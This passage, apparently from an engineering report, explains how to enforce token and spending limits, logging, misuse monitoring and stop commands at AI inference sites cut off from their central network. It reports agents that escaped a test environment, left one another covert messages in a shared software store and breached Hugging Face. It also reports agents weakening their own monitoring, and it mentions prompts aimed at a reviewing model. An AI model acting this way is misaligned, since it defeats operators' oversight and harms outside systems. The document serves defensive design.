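In the running example, the 19 connected sites still share a counter and the disconnected site has its own, so k is 2. The customer's limit of 10 million tokens an hour becomes 20 million, and over six hours the customer can exceed the intended limit by 60 million tokens. If the central counter fails and all 20 sites fall back on their own counters, the limit becomes 200 million an hour.

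The maximum usage in the first hour is slightly lower if the site keeps the last shared total. If the customer had already used u tokens when the link broke, each group allows L − u more, so the total for that hour is at most kL − (k − 1)u. With 4 million tokens already used, the maximum is 16 million. When the next hour begins, both counters reset to zero and the customer can use the full 20 million.

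The same arithmetic applies to other limits, such as the $100 cap on payments at a disconnected site. If three sites are cut off from each other, a customer can spend $300.

The excess may not show up afterwards. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes two isolated programs that each read a remaining budget of 1, spend it, and write 0. If the database keeps the most recent write when the link returns, the budget reads 0, which looks correct although the programs have spent 2. Sites should therefore store their usage separately and add it up.

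### Dividing the limit in advance

The simplest solution is to give each of the 20 sites a fixed share of 500,000 tokens an hour. The shares add up to the agreed limit of 10 million, so the customer can't exceed it however the network fails. But a customer who sends everything to the nearest site can use only 5 per cent of that limit, because the rest is allotted to other sites. A site running at full speed would use up its share in ten seconds and then refuse that customer's requests for the rest of the hour.

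Small fixed shares can cause refusals even when traffic is spread evenly on average, because the number of requests reaching each server varies by chance. LaunchDarkly divides a limit of 1,000 requests a second among 10 servers by giving each a limit of 117 rather than 100, so that there is a 95 per cent chance of not refusing traffic that the global limit would have allowed. The ten limits add up to 1,170, so this method suits cases where traffic can slightly exceed the global limit.

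A better solution is to make the shares unequal and let them move:

1. While the sites are connected, the centre divides the limit according to where each customer's traffic usually goes. The shares never add up to more than the limit.
2. Each site counts usage against its own share and doesn't consult anyone.
3. A site that is running low asks for more. The giver reduces its own share first and then sends a message, and the receiver adds the amount only when the message arrives.
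4. When a link breaks, the site keeps spending the share it has. No shares move across the break.

If a customer sends most requests to one site, the centre might give that site 6 million tokens an hour and divide the other 4 million among the remaining 19. The customer would then hardly notice if that site lost its link. If a different site lost its link, the customer would have about 210,000 tokens an hour there, which is probably enough for a site they seldom use.

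This method comes from database research. O'Neil's *The Escrow Transactional Method* (1986) borrowed the idea from banking, where an escrow account holds money for a particular purpose. The method lets a slow transaction set aside part of the stock, use what it needs, and return the rest when it finishes. Other transactions no longer have to wait for it to unlock the stock record.

The database tracks the lowest value the stock could reach if every unfinished transaction used everything it had set aside. Suppose there are 100 items and one transaction sets aside 50. A second transaction requests another 50, on condition that at least 20 remain. The database rejects the request because the stock could fall to zero. The second transaction then requests 20, on condition that at least 30 remain, and the database grants the request. This check ensures that the lowest possible stock never falls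 below the minimum attached to any unfinished request. If a communication line fails partway through a transaction, only the status of the items it set aside is uncertain, and other transactions can continue.

O'Neil designed the method for a single database. *The Demarcation Protocol* (Barbará-Millá and Garcia-Molina, 1994) applies a similar idea to separate sites. In its example, two airbases have 80 aircraft each and must keep at least 100 between them. Each base gets a minimum of 50, so it can send away 30 aircraft without consulting the other. The two minimums must always add up to at least 100.

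A base can raise its minimum at any time, because this only increases the total of the two minimums. It then tells the other base, which can lower its minimum by the same amount. A base that wants to lower its minimum must first ask the other to raise its own. If a message gets lost, the minimums add up to more than 100, so a few aircraft stay on the ground unnecessarily, but the bases never have too few. With a token limit, the safe direction is reversed, so a site can give up part of its share at any time but can take more only after another site has given it up.

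Shares also help in the example used to prove the CAP theorem, in which an engineer at headquarters lowers a limit from 10 million tokens to 1 million while a remote site is cut off. If the remote site's share is 500,000, headquarters can apply the new limit immediately by reducing the connected sites' shares to a total of 500,000, less anything they have already used that hour. The limit then holds during the partition, but headquarters can't lower it to 400,000, because the remote site may use its full share.

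The bounded counter extends the method to any number of sites and needs no central authority. Balegas, Serra and colleagues (2015), in *Extending Eventually Consistent Cloud Databases for Enforcing Numeric Invariants*, give the example of a counter that starts at 40 and must not fall below 10. This creates 30 "rights" to subtract one, which the system can divide equally among three sites. Each site calculates its remaining rights as follows:

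rights created + rights received − rights given away − rights spent

Only the site itself records what it has spent or given away, so those two figures are always up to date. It may not yet have a record of rights that another site has just sent, so its count of the rights it has left can be too low but never too high. *Conflict-free Replicated Data Types* (2018) states the invariant that, for a counter that must not go below zero, the subtractions allowed across all sites never exceed the counter's value. For an upper limit, each right is permission to add one, so a limit of 10 million tokens creates 10 million rights.

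Balegas and colleagues built a prototype in which a site running low on rights asks a site with more for half the difference. The request includes the total the requesting site has already received from the other, so a repeated message doesn't cause a second transfer. During a partition, sites on both sides can use the rights they hold but can't transfer any across it.

The researchers tested the prototype in three Amazon data centres in the United States and Europe, with clients subtracting from a counter that started at 6,000. The bounded counter never went past its limit, whereas an ordinary replicated counter did, even though each client checked it before subtracting, and the excess grew with the number of clients. Most operations on the bounded counter were fast because they used local rights, but there were occasional delays when a data centre had to fetch more rights from another region.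 Mazumdar and Chrysanthis extended escrow and demarcation to mobile devices that keep working while disconnected, which is much closer to the example site's situation.

Any method of enforcing the limit without a shared counter must divide it in advance. Zhu and Wang prove this for AI agents that share a budget. Suppose two isolated agents both try to spend the last unit, which is assigned to neither. Neither can tell whether the other has spent it, so if both are allowed to proceed, they can exceed the budget. During a partition, an agent can therefore safely spend only what it alone already holds.

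### Shares that expire

With permanent shares, if the site allotted 6 million tokens an hour loses power, 60 per cent of the customer's limit is unusable until the site returns. The centre can't distinguish a site that is down from one that is merely cut off. If it gives the 6 million to other sites while the original site is still serving, the customer can use that allowance twice.

A timed share solves this because it is a lease that the site may use for a duration D and renews regularly while connected. The centre may reassign the share only after it has expired at the site. No message can confirm the expiry during a partition, so the centre has to work it out from its own clock.

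The site starts its timer when it sends a renewal request, not when the reply arrives. The centre starts its timer when it grants the request, and waits time W before reassigning the share. Suppose each clock gains or loses at most a fraction ρ of elapsed time.

- If the site sends its request at time t, it stops using the share no later than t + D/(1 − ρ), which is when the slowest permitted clock has counted D.
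- The centre grants the request at time t or later, and the fastest permitted clock takes at least W/(1 + ρ) to count W. The centre therefore reassigns the share no earlier than t + W/(1 + ρ).

The site has always stopped before the centre reassigns the share if

W > D × (1 + ρ) / (1 − ρ)

Each part of the limit then has at most one holder at any moment. For small ρ, the right-hand side is about D × (1 + 2ρ). With the clock error of 50 parts per million used earlier and a one-hour share, the centre has to wait slightly more than one hour and 0.36 seconds. The two clocks don't have to agree on the time of day.

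The proof depends on when the site's timer starts. If it started when the reply arrived, a reply delayed ten minutes in a network queue would let the site keep its share ten minutes too long. As with policy bundles, administrators must not be able to set the timer back. After a restart, the site should also treat its share as expired unless it can verify how much time has passed.

A language model's answer that begins one second before the share expires may continue for several minutes, so the centre should add the longest permitted answer time to W. The centre also can't measure how much of the share the site used in the current hour. If a share of 500,000 tokens expires at half past two and the centre immediately gives all of it to another site, the customer could use 1,000,000 tokens between two and three o'clock, so the centre should count the whole share as spent until three.

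When a site's timed share expires, the site must refuse the customer's requests. The operator can avoid this by combining timed shares with small permanent ones. For example, each of the 20 sites could have a permanent share of 100,000 tokens an hour, 2 million in total, while the other 8 million move between sites in one-hour shares. In a six-hour outage, the customer would have the larger share for at most the first hour and 100,000 tokens an hour after that.

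This also limits the damage if staff revoke the customer's access in the second hour. With only the permanent share, the customer could use 400,000 tokens (about 800 replies) in the last four hours of the outage, instead of 40 million.

The centre can also lose its record of the shares it has granted. In Doorman, a rate limiter that leases capacity to clients, a new server takes over with no record of existing leases. It therefore starts in a "learning mode", in which clients report the capacity they have and the server renews it. After a few rounds, every client has probably reported. A disconnected site can't report, though, so the new server should also wait out the longest lease its predecessor could have granted.

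### Envoy's two limiters

Envoy, the open-source proxy on which Alauda's AI gateway runs, has two ways to enforce a global limit. In the older one, Envoy checks every request with a remote service. According to Envoy's *Rate limit (proto)*, the proxy waits 20 milliseconds for a response by default. If the service doesn't respond, Envoy allows the request unless an administrator has turned on `failure_mode_deny`.

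If a site loses its connection to a central limit service, Envoy's default removes the limit. The customer could then use everything the site can produce, which is 18 times the limit. Administrators can also set Envoy to refuse only a percentage of requests, but refusing half of them doesn't cap the total, because a customer can send twice as many.

The newer limiter is much closer to the quota shares described above. Envoy's *Rate Limit Quota (Work-In-Progress)* explains that a quota service gives each copy of Envoy an assignment for each "bucket", a group of requests such as those from one customer. Each copy enforces its assignments locally and regularly reports how many requests it has received, and the service uses these reports to adjust the assignments. If the connection to the service fails, Envoy's behavior depends on the state of the assignment.

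| State at the disconnected site | What Envoy does | Does the global limit hold? |
|---|---|---|
| No assignment yet | Allows everything, refuses everything or applies a preset rate | Only if it refuses everything, or if the centre has set the preset rate aside |
| Assignment still valid | Applies the assignment | Yes, if the assignments add up to no more than the limit |
| Assignment expired, with a preset fallback | Applies the fallback | Only if the centre has set the fallback aside |
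| Assignment expired, reusing the last one | Continues as before | Only if the centre never reassigns it |

Reusing the last assignment, a form of failing static, makes a timed share permanent without notifying the centre. If the centre reassigns the share after it expires, the disconnected site and the new holder can both use it. An operator should either set a smaller fallback and count it against the limit in advance, or never reassign the share.

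Envoy starts with no quota assignments, so if it restarts during the outage, every customer is subject to the rule configured for use before any assignment. The same rule applies to a customer who first appears at the site during the outage. In Envoy's own example, the text describes a default bucket that allows 1,000 requests a second until the service assigns a quota, but the configuration below it allows every request. Someone who copied that configuration would have no limit on that bucket after a restart.

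Leaving values unset is also risky. According to Envoy's *Rate Limit Quota Service (RLQS) (proto)*, an assignment without a time to live never expires, and one without a rate allows every request. A time to live of zero makes the assignment expire immediately. For the example site, the operator would set a time to live of one hour and use the permanent share as the fallback before any assignment arrives and after one expires. If the site runs several copies of Envoy, the operator must divide that share among them, because each copy counts requests separately.

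The quota filter isn't ready for production, according to its documentation. In version 1.39.0, the protocol was still a work in progress, and Envoy's security team didn't support it. The notes for the next release, Envoy's *1.40.0 (Pending)*, list no behaviour changes to it. According to Envoy's *Rate limit service*, no open-source version of the quota server is available, but the filter works with Google Cloud's service.

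A disconnected site might use Envoy's purely local rate limiter instead of a shared counter. The release notes for version 1.40.0 describe a fix for a bug in this limiter that involved shadow mode, which lets administrators see what a rule would block without enforcing it. Once a rule in shadow mode reached its limit, Envoy stopped checking the remaining rules, including the enforced ones. A test that looked only at the first few requests would have missed this, so engineers should keep sending requests until every limit runs out.

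### When the cost is known only afterwards

Another problem with using Envoy's quota protocol for language models is that it reports numbers of requests, not tokens. Token limits are harder to enforce because nobody knows how many tokens a reply will use until the model has finished it. In the setup that Alauda describes, the gateway counts zero tokens for each request when it arrives and adds the actual number to a counter in Redis afterwards.

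This allows customers to exceed the limit even without a partition. Suppose 5,000 tokens of a share remain and 50 requests arrive together. All 50 pass the check, because the counter is still below the limit. If each request uses 800 tokens, the customer uses 40,000 tokens in total.

Alauda uses a shared Redis counter because Envoy's local limiter can't add up token counts taken from replies. If Redis is unreachable, requests go through uncounted by default. An operator could use this setup at a disconnected site by putting a Redis database there and setting the local limit to the site's share. The site could then count tokens throughout the outage, although simultaneous requests would still be a problem.

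O'Neil's method solves that problem too, if the gateway reserves the most a reply could cost and refunds the unused part afterwards:

1. The gateway counts the tokens in the request and adds the maximum length of the reply. For a request of 300 tokens and a maximum reply of 4,000, it reserves 4,300.
2. If the site's share has fewer than 4,300 tokens left, the gateway refuses the request or makes it wait.
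3. The inference engine stops the reply at 4,000 tokens, even in the middle of a sentence.
4. If the reply turns out to be 500 tokens long, the gateway charges 800 and returns 3,500 to the share.

Tokens spent plus tokens reserved then never exceed the share. With 5,000 tokens left, the gateway admits one of the 50 requests and holds or refuses the others. After the refund, 4,200 tokens remain, too few for another request of the same size. The customer cannot use those tokens, but they are less than 1 per cent of a 500,000-token share.

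A longer maximum reply reduces the number of requests a share can support at once, because the gateway reserves the maximum for each request. If the maximum is 64,000 tokens, a share of 500,000 supports only seven requests at once, even if most replies are short. A permanent share of 100,000 supports only one. The operator can lower the maximum during an outage, or the gateway can reserve tokens in blocks of perhaps 4,000. Reserving each block before the model generates it keeps usage within the limit, but a reply may stop partway through if the share runs out.

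The gateway also needs a rule for requests whose outcome it never receives. Zhu and Wang show why refunding the reservation after a time-out is unsafe. Suppose a user authorises two payments, and a coordinator allocates one each to agents A and B. B makes its payment. A sends a payment request, but the reply gets lost, so the coordinator treats A as failed and reallocates its payment to B. B makes a second payment, and then A's original payment goes through. The agents have made three payments when the user authorised only two, even though the coordinator never had more than two allocated at a time.

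A longer time-out doesn't fix this, because the coordinator still can't distinguish a failed payment from one whose confirmation is late. Giving each payment a unique number so that the payment service ignores repeats doesn't fix it either, because A's payment and B's second payment are separate payments with different numbers.

Zhu and Wang's design keeps the amount reserved until the payment service either confirms the payment or proves that it didn't accept the request and never will. If neither happens, the amount stays reserved permanently. They checked the design with a model checker, which explores every possible sequence of events in a small version of a system, and by deliberately crashing a two-process prototype. They haven't shown how it performs in production.

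The uncertainty usually ends quickly for text that the site's own model generates, because the gateway and the inference engine are in the same building. The gateway can safely record the final usage once the engine reports that it has stopped. If the engine has crashed and lost its count, the gateway should count the full reservation as used. A payment that an agent sent to an outside service just before the link broke may stay uncertain for all six hours. The site should count it as spent throughout, even if the customer has to wait to make another payment.

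## Monitoring and responding to incidents while disconnected

A quota share limits how much a customer can use a model during an outage, but the operator also needs to know what the customer is using the model for. Monitoring covers whole conversations, an account's history or the traffic of all 20 sites, and can raise an alarm about something the safety filter allowed.

### What a site can detect alone

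The disconnected site can still scan every conversation, count each account's blocked requests and raise an alarm in the building. It can't link accounts across sites, compare its traffic with the rest of the fleet's or consult a reviewer at the centre.

| Misuse | What the site can detect alone | What needs the centre |
|---|---|---|
| A user asks for help with a weapon | The conversation, if the local guard model recognises it | A specialist's view of a borderline case |
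| An account keeps rewording a blocked request | Attempts at this site | Attempts at the other 19 sites |
| A thief uses a stolen key | A change from the customer's usual traffic here | Use in two distant cities at once |
| One person runs many accounts | Similar prompts or a shared network address | Shared payment details, and accounts at other sites |
| A new attack spreads | A sudden rise in strange requests | Reports from other sites, and the fix |
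| Agents cooperate without permission | Contact between agents at this site | Contact with agents elsewhere |

Suppose the central monitor flags any account with 20 blocked requests in an hour, and an attacker sends three forbidden requests to each of ten sites. If one site is cut off, the monitor still counts 27 and can suspend the account everywhere else. The disconnected site counts only three, so the account stays open there.

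Lowering the site's threshold to three blocks an hour would catch this attacker but also flag many innocent customers. If the filter's errors are independent and occur at the 0.61 per cent false-positive rate that Microsoft measured for the smaller Llama Guard, a customer who sends 200 harmless requests an hour would have about a one in eight chance of reaching that threshold each hour.

Comparing sites also helps to explain a change. If questions about nerve agents triple, the cause may be a news story if the increase is everywhere, but an attack is more likely if it is at only one site. A disconnected site can't make this comparison.

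Reviewers need to examine an agent's actions as a sequence because, as OpenAI has pointed out, steps that look harmless one at a time can add up to something nobody would approve. If a task moved to the site shortly before the link broke, its earlier steps may be stored only at the centre. The operator can avoid this by moving the task's history with it.

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a monitoring system with several layers: probes that read the model's internal activity, a second model that reviews its behaviour, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and finally people. The probes, the reviewing model and an investigative agent could all run at a disconnected site, but the agent could search only local records.

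This much monitoring takes a lot of computation. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates the overhead at about 20 per cent of the computation being monitored, though it varies widely between workloads. At that rate, if the example site ran all its monitoring on its own 64 GPUs, about 53 would be left for the model, and output would fall from 50,000 tokens a second to about 42,000. OpenAI's estimate is for training and testing its own models, so a site that only offers chat might need less.

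### Store-and-forward logs

With store-and-forward logging, a site writes records to its own disk and sends them to the centre when it can. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalogue from the US standards agency that engineers usually call SP 800-53, includes this method among its controls for log storage. A version for the example site could work as follows:

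1. The gateway logs each request before passing it to the model, and logs the reply before the user gets it. A crash then can't leave a reply with no record.
2. The logger gives each record the next number in an unbroken series. It adds the time in UTC, the account, the filter's verdict, and the versions of the model and filter.
3. The logger computes a hash for each record from the record itself, its number and the previous record's hash.
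4. When the link returns, the site sends the records in order. The centre checks the numbers and recomputes the hashes, and the site deletes a record only after the centre confirms that it has stored it.

A gap in the record numbers shows that a record is missing. If someone edits record 5,000, its hash changes, and so does every hash after it. But an intruder who controls the logger can recompute all of these hashes, so a hash chain alone isn't enough to detect tampering.

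Secret keys can protect the records written before the intruder arrived. The logger adds a code to each record, computed from the record and the current key. It then replaces the key with a hash of the key and erases the old one. The centre has the first key, so it can compute all the others and check every code. An intruder who takes over at two o'clock gets only the current key, and can't use it to recover the earlier keys needed to forge records from half past one.

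The intruder can still delete the last part of the log. To reveal this, the logger can write a short "still running" record every ten seconds, even when there is no traffic. If the log stops at half past one and the site was serving users until three, staff at the centre can tell that an hour and a half is missing. But they can't trust anything the logger wrote after the takeover.

None of this detects a request that the gateway never logged. To find such requests, the centre can compare the log with the inference engine's token count. If the engine generated 1.08 billion tokens and the log accounts for 1.05 billion, about 60,000 replies of 500 tokens are missing from the log.

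### Log size and delayed review

If the log uses 12 bytes per token, including the prompt and other details, six hours at full load takes up about 13 GB. A link of 100 megabits per second carries 12.5 megabytes a second, so the upload takes about 17 minutes. New records arrive at 4.8 megabits per second during the upload and add less than a minute. A backup link of 3 megabits per second couldn't keep up with the new records.

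Agent logs can be much larger if the gateway saves the whole conversation again at every step. With 50,000 tokens of history in each request, the six-hour log would be about 445 GB and take almost ten hours to upload. The gateway should save only what is new at each step.

Thirteen gigabytes is a tiny part of a modern disk, so storing the records is a small problem for a chat service. The delay in reviewing them matters much more. Suppose a thief uses a stolen key to write scam emails at the disconnected site, where the quota share is 500,000 tokens an hour, enough for 1,000 emails. If the central monitor normally spots such a theft in 30 minutes, the thief can write 500 emails. If the theft starts when the link breaks and only the centre can recognise it, the thief can write 6,000. Even a perfect log only helps the operator find and warn the victims after the emails have gone out.

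The site can shorten the delay slightly by sending its alarms first, then the conversations it flagged, and then everything else. If it flagged 1 per cent of conversations, the flagged ones would take about ten seconds to upload.

The centre should also analyse old records by the time in each record, not by when they arrive. Otherwise, six hours of traffic arriving in 17 minutes looks like a 21-fold surge. The centre should recheck the same hours at the other 19 sites too, because an account with eight blocked requests at the disconnected site and 15 elsewhere passes the threshold of 20 only after it combines the logs.

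Repeating the local scan at the centre would probably find little that the first scan missed. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes Anthropic's test of its monitoring with 40 specially designed simulated attacks. The monitoring missed half of the attacks in all ten trials and caught only eight every time. A second scan by the same monitor could therefore help with at most the remaining 12. The centre should use a different monitor or human reviewers, particularly for conversations that the local monitor passed.

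### When the log disk fills

A 100 GB log disk would last the example site about 46 hours at full load, but an attacker can fill it in about 13 minutes if the gateway saves refused requests in full. That would take 250,000 junk requests of 400 kilobytes each, sent over a connection of one gigabit per second. The gateway should therefore keep only a hash and the first few thousand characters of a request it refuses for being too long.

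NIST's control for logging failures, AU-5, requires the system to alert staff within a set time and then take further action, with the operator choosing the staff, the time limit and the action. NIST's examples of further action are overwriting the oldest records, stopping the log and shutting down the system. Each is a poor first response for a public model. Overwriting erases records from the start of the outage, stopping the log leaves the model running without records, and a sudden shutdown can interrupt an agent halfway through a task.

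AU-5 also has five optional enhancements, which allow a more gradual response. One of them calls for alerts within seconds of serious failures, such as a broken disk. The operator of the example site could use the other four like this:

| State of the log | What the site does | Enhancement |
|---|---|---|
| 50% full | Warns staff at the site and, by mobile phone, at the centre | AU-5(1), capacity warning |
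| 75% full | Delays or refuses some requests so that the log grows more slowly | AU-5(3), traffic thresholds |
| 90% full, or the main logger fails | Offers only search of approved documents, and writes short records to a second disk | AU-5(4), degraded mode, and AU-5(5), alternate logging |
| No working log | Brings agents to a safe stopping point, then stops the model | AU-5(4), shutdown |

The short records could contain the account, time, token count and filter scores, but no text. At 200 bytes per reply, 10 GB would last almost six days. Reviewers could use the records to find suspicious accounts but couldn't learn what the model had told anyone, so the site shouldn't offer open-ended chat while it keeps only short records.

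### OpenAI's procedure after the Hugging Face incident

A log or an alarm is useful only if someone acts on it. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped their isolated environment during cybersecurity tests and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that agents meant to work separately had passed discoveries to each other by leaving messages in a shared software store.

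OpenAI had several earlier warnings. An internal team noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled a related outage on 5 July didn't know about the message board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool also sent an alert on 27 June. The timeline in OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* lists another alert at 12:03 UTC on 19 July. Responders began stopping the tests at 17:37, more than five and a half hours later. By then, agents had gained full control of a machine in one of OpenAI's clusters.

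OpenAI has since changed its procedure. Monitors examine the model's tool actions and its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes while it works. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of the monitors flagging a concern, and the most severe alerts page the safety, security and research teams at any hour. If those teams can't confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

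The rule covers OpenAI's own research work, such as training and testing. OpenAI reports that its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. But its investigators improved those monitors with hindsight about this incident, so detection may be slower for a different kind of attack. Even when everyone meets the targets, an hour can pass between detection and the pause.

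### Who responds at an isolated site

At the example site, the people who normally receive the page are on the other side of the broken link. The operator can still reach them if the site has a second connection, such as a mobile phone or satellite link. An average reply and its log details take up about six kilobytes, so even a very slow connection can carry a flagged conversation to a reviewer within seconds. The reviewer can then phone someone at the site. The second connection mustn't share a cable or a login service with the main one, and an attacker who cut the main link may have cut the second one too.

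If the second connection fails, someone at the site has to decide whether to pause the activity. A server technician may not be able to judge whether a chemistry conversation is dangerous, but doesn't need to, because OpenAI's rule is to pause when in doubt. The operator needs to give the technician written authority to do this before the outage. Microsoft's guidance on AI incidents similarly calls for at least one way to contain the harm within 60 minutes of declaring an incident, without waiting to find the root cause.

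Many small sites have nobody in the building at night, so software has to pause the activity if nobody responds. OpenAI is working on this for its own tests and eventually wants fully autonomous shutdown for severe problems. A false alarm can be disruptive at a disconnected site because nobody may be able to lift the pause until the link returns.

The table below shows the average cost over six hours if the first false alarm immediately stops the whole model for the rest of the outage. It uses the earlier figures of 100 replies a second, each worth 2 cents.

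| False alarms | Chance of at least one | Average service lost | Average value lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 replies | Almost 100% | 5.7 hours | $41,200 |
| 1 in 1 million replies | 88% | 3.5 hours | $25,500 |
| 1 in 10 million replies | 19% | 0.6 hours | $4,300 |

Under the invented harm figures used earlier to choose fallbacks, a working filter lets through about $22,700 of expected harm in six hours. At one false alarm per million replies, stopping the whole site costs more than that, so it wouldn't be worthwhile even if it prevented all the harm. Stopping the site becomes worthwhile at one false alarm per 10 million replies if it prevents at least about a fifth of the harm.

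Pausing one account is far cheaper. A customer who gets 200 replies an hour loses at most $24 of value in six hours, so the site can pause the account as soon as the alarm sounds and investigate afterwards, instead of letting the activity continue for up to 30 minutes. The site should let an agent reach a safe stopping point before pausing it, unless the agent's next step is the dangerous one.

Stopping the whole model makes sense when the alarm suggests that the fault extends beyond one account. Examples are a filter that passes the phrase it should always block, an agent that tries to change its own permissions, and several unrelated accounts that get the same forbidden instructions within minutes. The alarm then has to trigger a stop mechanism that works without the centre.

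### Keeping the monitor separate

A monitor cannot protect a site from an agent that can disable it. OpenAI reported in October 2026 that agents had weakened its internal safety monitoring, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). The monitor at a disconnected site therefore needs its own machine and credentials, and no agent should be able to use either.

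At the example site, a ninth machine could hold the log and the monitor. The eight GPU machines could send it new records but couldn't read, change or delete old ones. NIST recommends storing logs on a physically separate system so that an intruder who takes over the monitored system doesn't also get the records. Its other options include running the log machine on a different operating system, so that one software flaw doesn't expose both systems, and requiring two people to approve any deletion.

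A separate machine won't help if its credentials are in the same store as the other machines' credentials. During the Hugging Face incident, agents exposed secrets that included credentials for OpenAI's own cybersecurity monitoring tool. The ninth machine's credentials should be in a store that the GPU machines can't reach, and must still work when the central login service is unavailable.

A probe can't move to the ninth machine because it has to run beside the model, where an agent that breaks out of its environment might tamper with it. The probe should send the ninth machine a score for every reply, and the ninth machine should treat a missing score as an alarm. A probe that has been tampered with could still send false scores, so the ninth machine also has to review the text and tool calls itself.

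A user or an agent can write instructions to the model that reviews this text, for example telling it to mark the conversation as safe, so the reviewing model should be able to raise an alarm but not cancel one or change any settings. Changes to the alarm rules should arrive only in signed bundles, like changes to the filter, so that neither an agent nor a local administrator can relax them during the outage.

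The gateway must also detect when the monitor stops. It can require the ninth machine to acknowledge each batch of records, and treat a minute without acknowledgements as a logging failure under AU-5. A single crash of that machine would then restrict the whole site, so the operator should install a second log machine with different credentials.

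## Stopping a model that cannot receive a stop command

A local alarm can trigger a stop when the evidence of trouble is at the site, but often the evidence is elsewhere. Staff at the centre may discover, hours after the link broke, that a model version leaks customers' data or that someone has stolen the credentials its agents use. Any stop command they send then will not reach the model.

### Why no local rule can obey a lost order

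In two versions of the six-hour cut, the link breaks at noon. In the first, staff at the centre are happy with the model and send nothing. In the second, they order it to stop at 2:30 pm, but the network loses the order. The site receives no messages from the centre in either version, so if local traffic is also the same, any rule it follows must lead to the same action in both. A rule that keeps the model running at 3 pm does so against orders in the second version, while a rule that has stopped it by then has also stopped it in the first, when nobody wanted that.

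This is the argument behind the CAP theorem, applied to a stop order instead of a lowered token limit. Sending the order repeatedly doesn't help if the network loses every copy. Randomizing the site's stopping rule doesn't help either, because a site that tosses a coin every minute is equally likely to stop whether or not the order was sent. A better local monitor helps only if the reason for the order has some detectable effect at the site.

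Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, reaches the same conclusion about stolen or smuggled chips, since nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to hardware that is shielded, offline and in an unknown place. Petrie proposes a dead man's switch, which lets the chip work only while it keeps receiving permission and shuts it down when permission stops arriving.

### Replacing the order with a lease

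For a served model, the permission can be a lease of length D that the site renews at intervals of R:

1. The site creates a random number, starts a timer and sends the number to the centre.
2. The centre checks its list of stopped models. If this one isn't on the list, the centre signs a reply that contains the number and the lease length.
3. The site checks the signature and the number. The new lease ends when the timer from step 1 reaches D.
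4. If a lease ends without a renewal, the site accepts no new work, completes or undoes the current steps, and stops the model.

To stop the model, staff add it to the list. They also send an ordinary stop command, which works immediately if the link is up.

If a site renews a lease of length D every R, its last renewal was at most R before the link broke, so at least D − R of the lease remains. The model therefore keeps running through any outage shorter than about D − R.

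In the worst case for stopping, the site renews just before staff add the model to the list. The lease then has D left to run on the site's clock. If that clock can run slow by a fraction ρ, and work already under way takes up to F to finish, an unreachable site stops within about

D + ρD + F

With a 24-hour lease and the earlier clock error of 50 parts per million, ρD is about four seconds. F is usually larger. A 4,000-token reply at 50 tokens a second takes 80 seconds, and an agent's task might take an hour unless the site refuses to start steps that can't finish in time.

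| | D = 10 minutes, R = 1 minute | D = 24 hours, R = 1 hour |
|---|---|---|
| Outages the model always survives | Under 9 minutes | Under 23 hours |
| Lease ends after the link breaks | 9 to 10 minutes | 23 to 24 hours |
| Six-hour cut, no stop order | Loses about 5 hours 50 minutes of service | Loses nothing |
| Six-hour cut, stop order after 2.5 hours | Model has already stopped | Model runs for 3.5 more hours |

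With the ten-minute lease, the example site produces at most about 30 million tokens after the link breaks, and gives up more than a billion that customers might have wanted. With the 24-hour lease, the stop order takes effect only because the link returns. If the link stayed down for a week, the 24-hour lease would still end the service within a day, whereas a site with ordinary edge autonomy could keep running the model all week.

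Every protocol faces this trade-off. Suppose a model keeps running through every outage shorter than T. If staff order a stop just after the link breaks, and the outage lasts almost T, the model runs for almost T despite the order. So no design that tolerates outages of length T can guarantee stopping an unreachable model sooner than T. A lease exceeds that limit only by R, F and the clock error. Renewing it more often reduces the excess and adds almost no network traffic, because each message is tiny.

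How long the lease should be depends on how often staff would order a stop and how much harm the model does if it keeps running when it should be off. At 100 replies a second and 2 cents each, the example site's service is worth $7,200 an hour. Suppose staff order a stop four times a year, at random times. After ten minutes without contact, the site is so unlikely to have missed an order that stopping makes sense only if a model that should be off does more than about $95 million of harm an hour. That threshold falls to $2.6 million an hour after six hours and about $660,000 after 24 hours. On these invented numbers, ten minutes is far too short for a chatbot. Like the earlier estimate for missed updates, this one fails if an attacker cuts the link.

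Leases also add a way for every site to fail at once. If the renewal service goes down, all 20 models stop within D, although nothing is wrong with any of them. In OpenAI's outage of December 2024, the first cluster took more than 80 minutes to recover after the alerts. Ten-minute leases issued through the clusters' control planes would have expired long before then. The renewal service should be small, run on its own machines and depend on as little else as possible.

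### Separate leases for tools and text

An agent that can send money needs a shorter lease than a chatbot, so a site that offers both can set separate leases for tool use and plain text. Suppose the tool lease lasts ten minutes and is renewed every minute, while the text lease lasts nine hours and is renewed every hour. In the six-hour cut, the model loses its tools after nine to ten minutes but can chat throughout. The 2:30 pm stop order still can't end the chat until the link returns at 6 pm, but the model lost the ability to make payments or send email more than two hours before the order. If the link stayed down, chat would end between 8 pm and 9 pm.

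The signed policy bundle described earlier serves as the nine-hour lease, because it already expires after nine hours and the centre reissues it hourly. The tool lease requires a separate short message. The program that holds the tool passwords checks the tool lease before every call, and the gateway checks the text lease before every reply.

Tool leases are less effective when customers run the tools themselves. Many programs send a model a list of functions, get back text that names a function and its inputs, and run that function on the customer's own computer. The site never makes the call, so it has no password to withhold. Once the tool lease ends, the site can refuse requests that list functions, but a determined customer can ask for the same commands in ordinary prose. Only the text lease effectively limits customers who run their own tools, so the operator may want to give them a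 shorter one.

### The one-epoch rule and its weakness

One recent design sets the lease to a minute. Sharma (2026), in *Ethical Hyper-Velocity (EHV)*, proposes a system for controlling AI agents in regulated fields such as medicine. It divides time into epochs, which last 60 seconds in the healthcare version. Once per epoch, protected hardware proves which policy it is enforcing, by the kind of attestation discussed earlier. Between these checks it compares each action with a local copy of the policy, which is much faster than asking the centre every time. The partition rule is

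t − t(last attestation) > epoch length ⟹ deny every action

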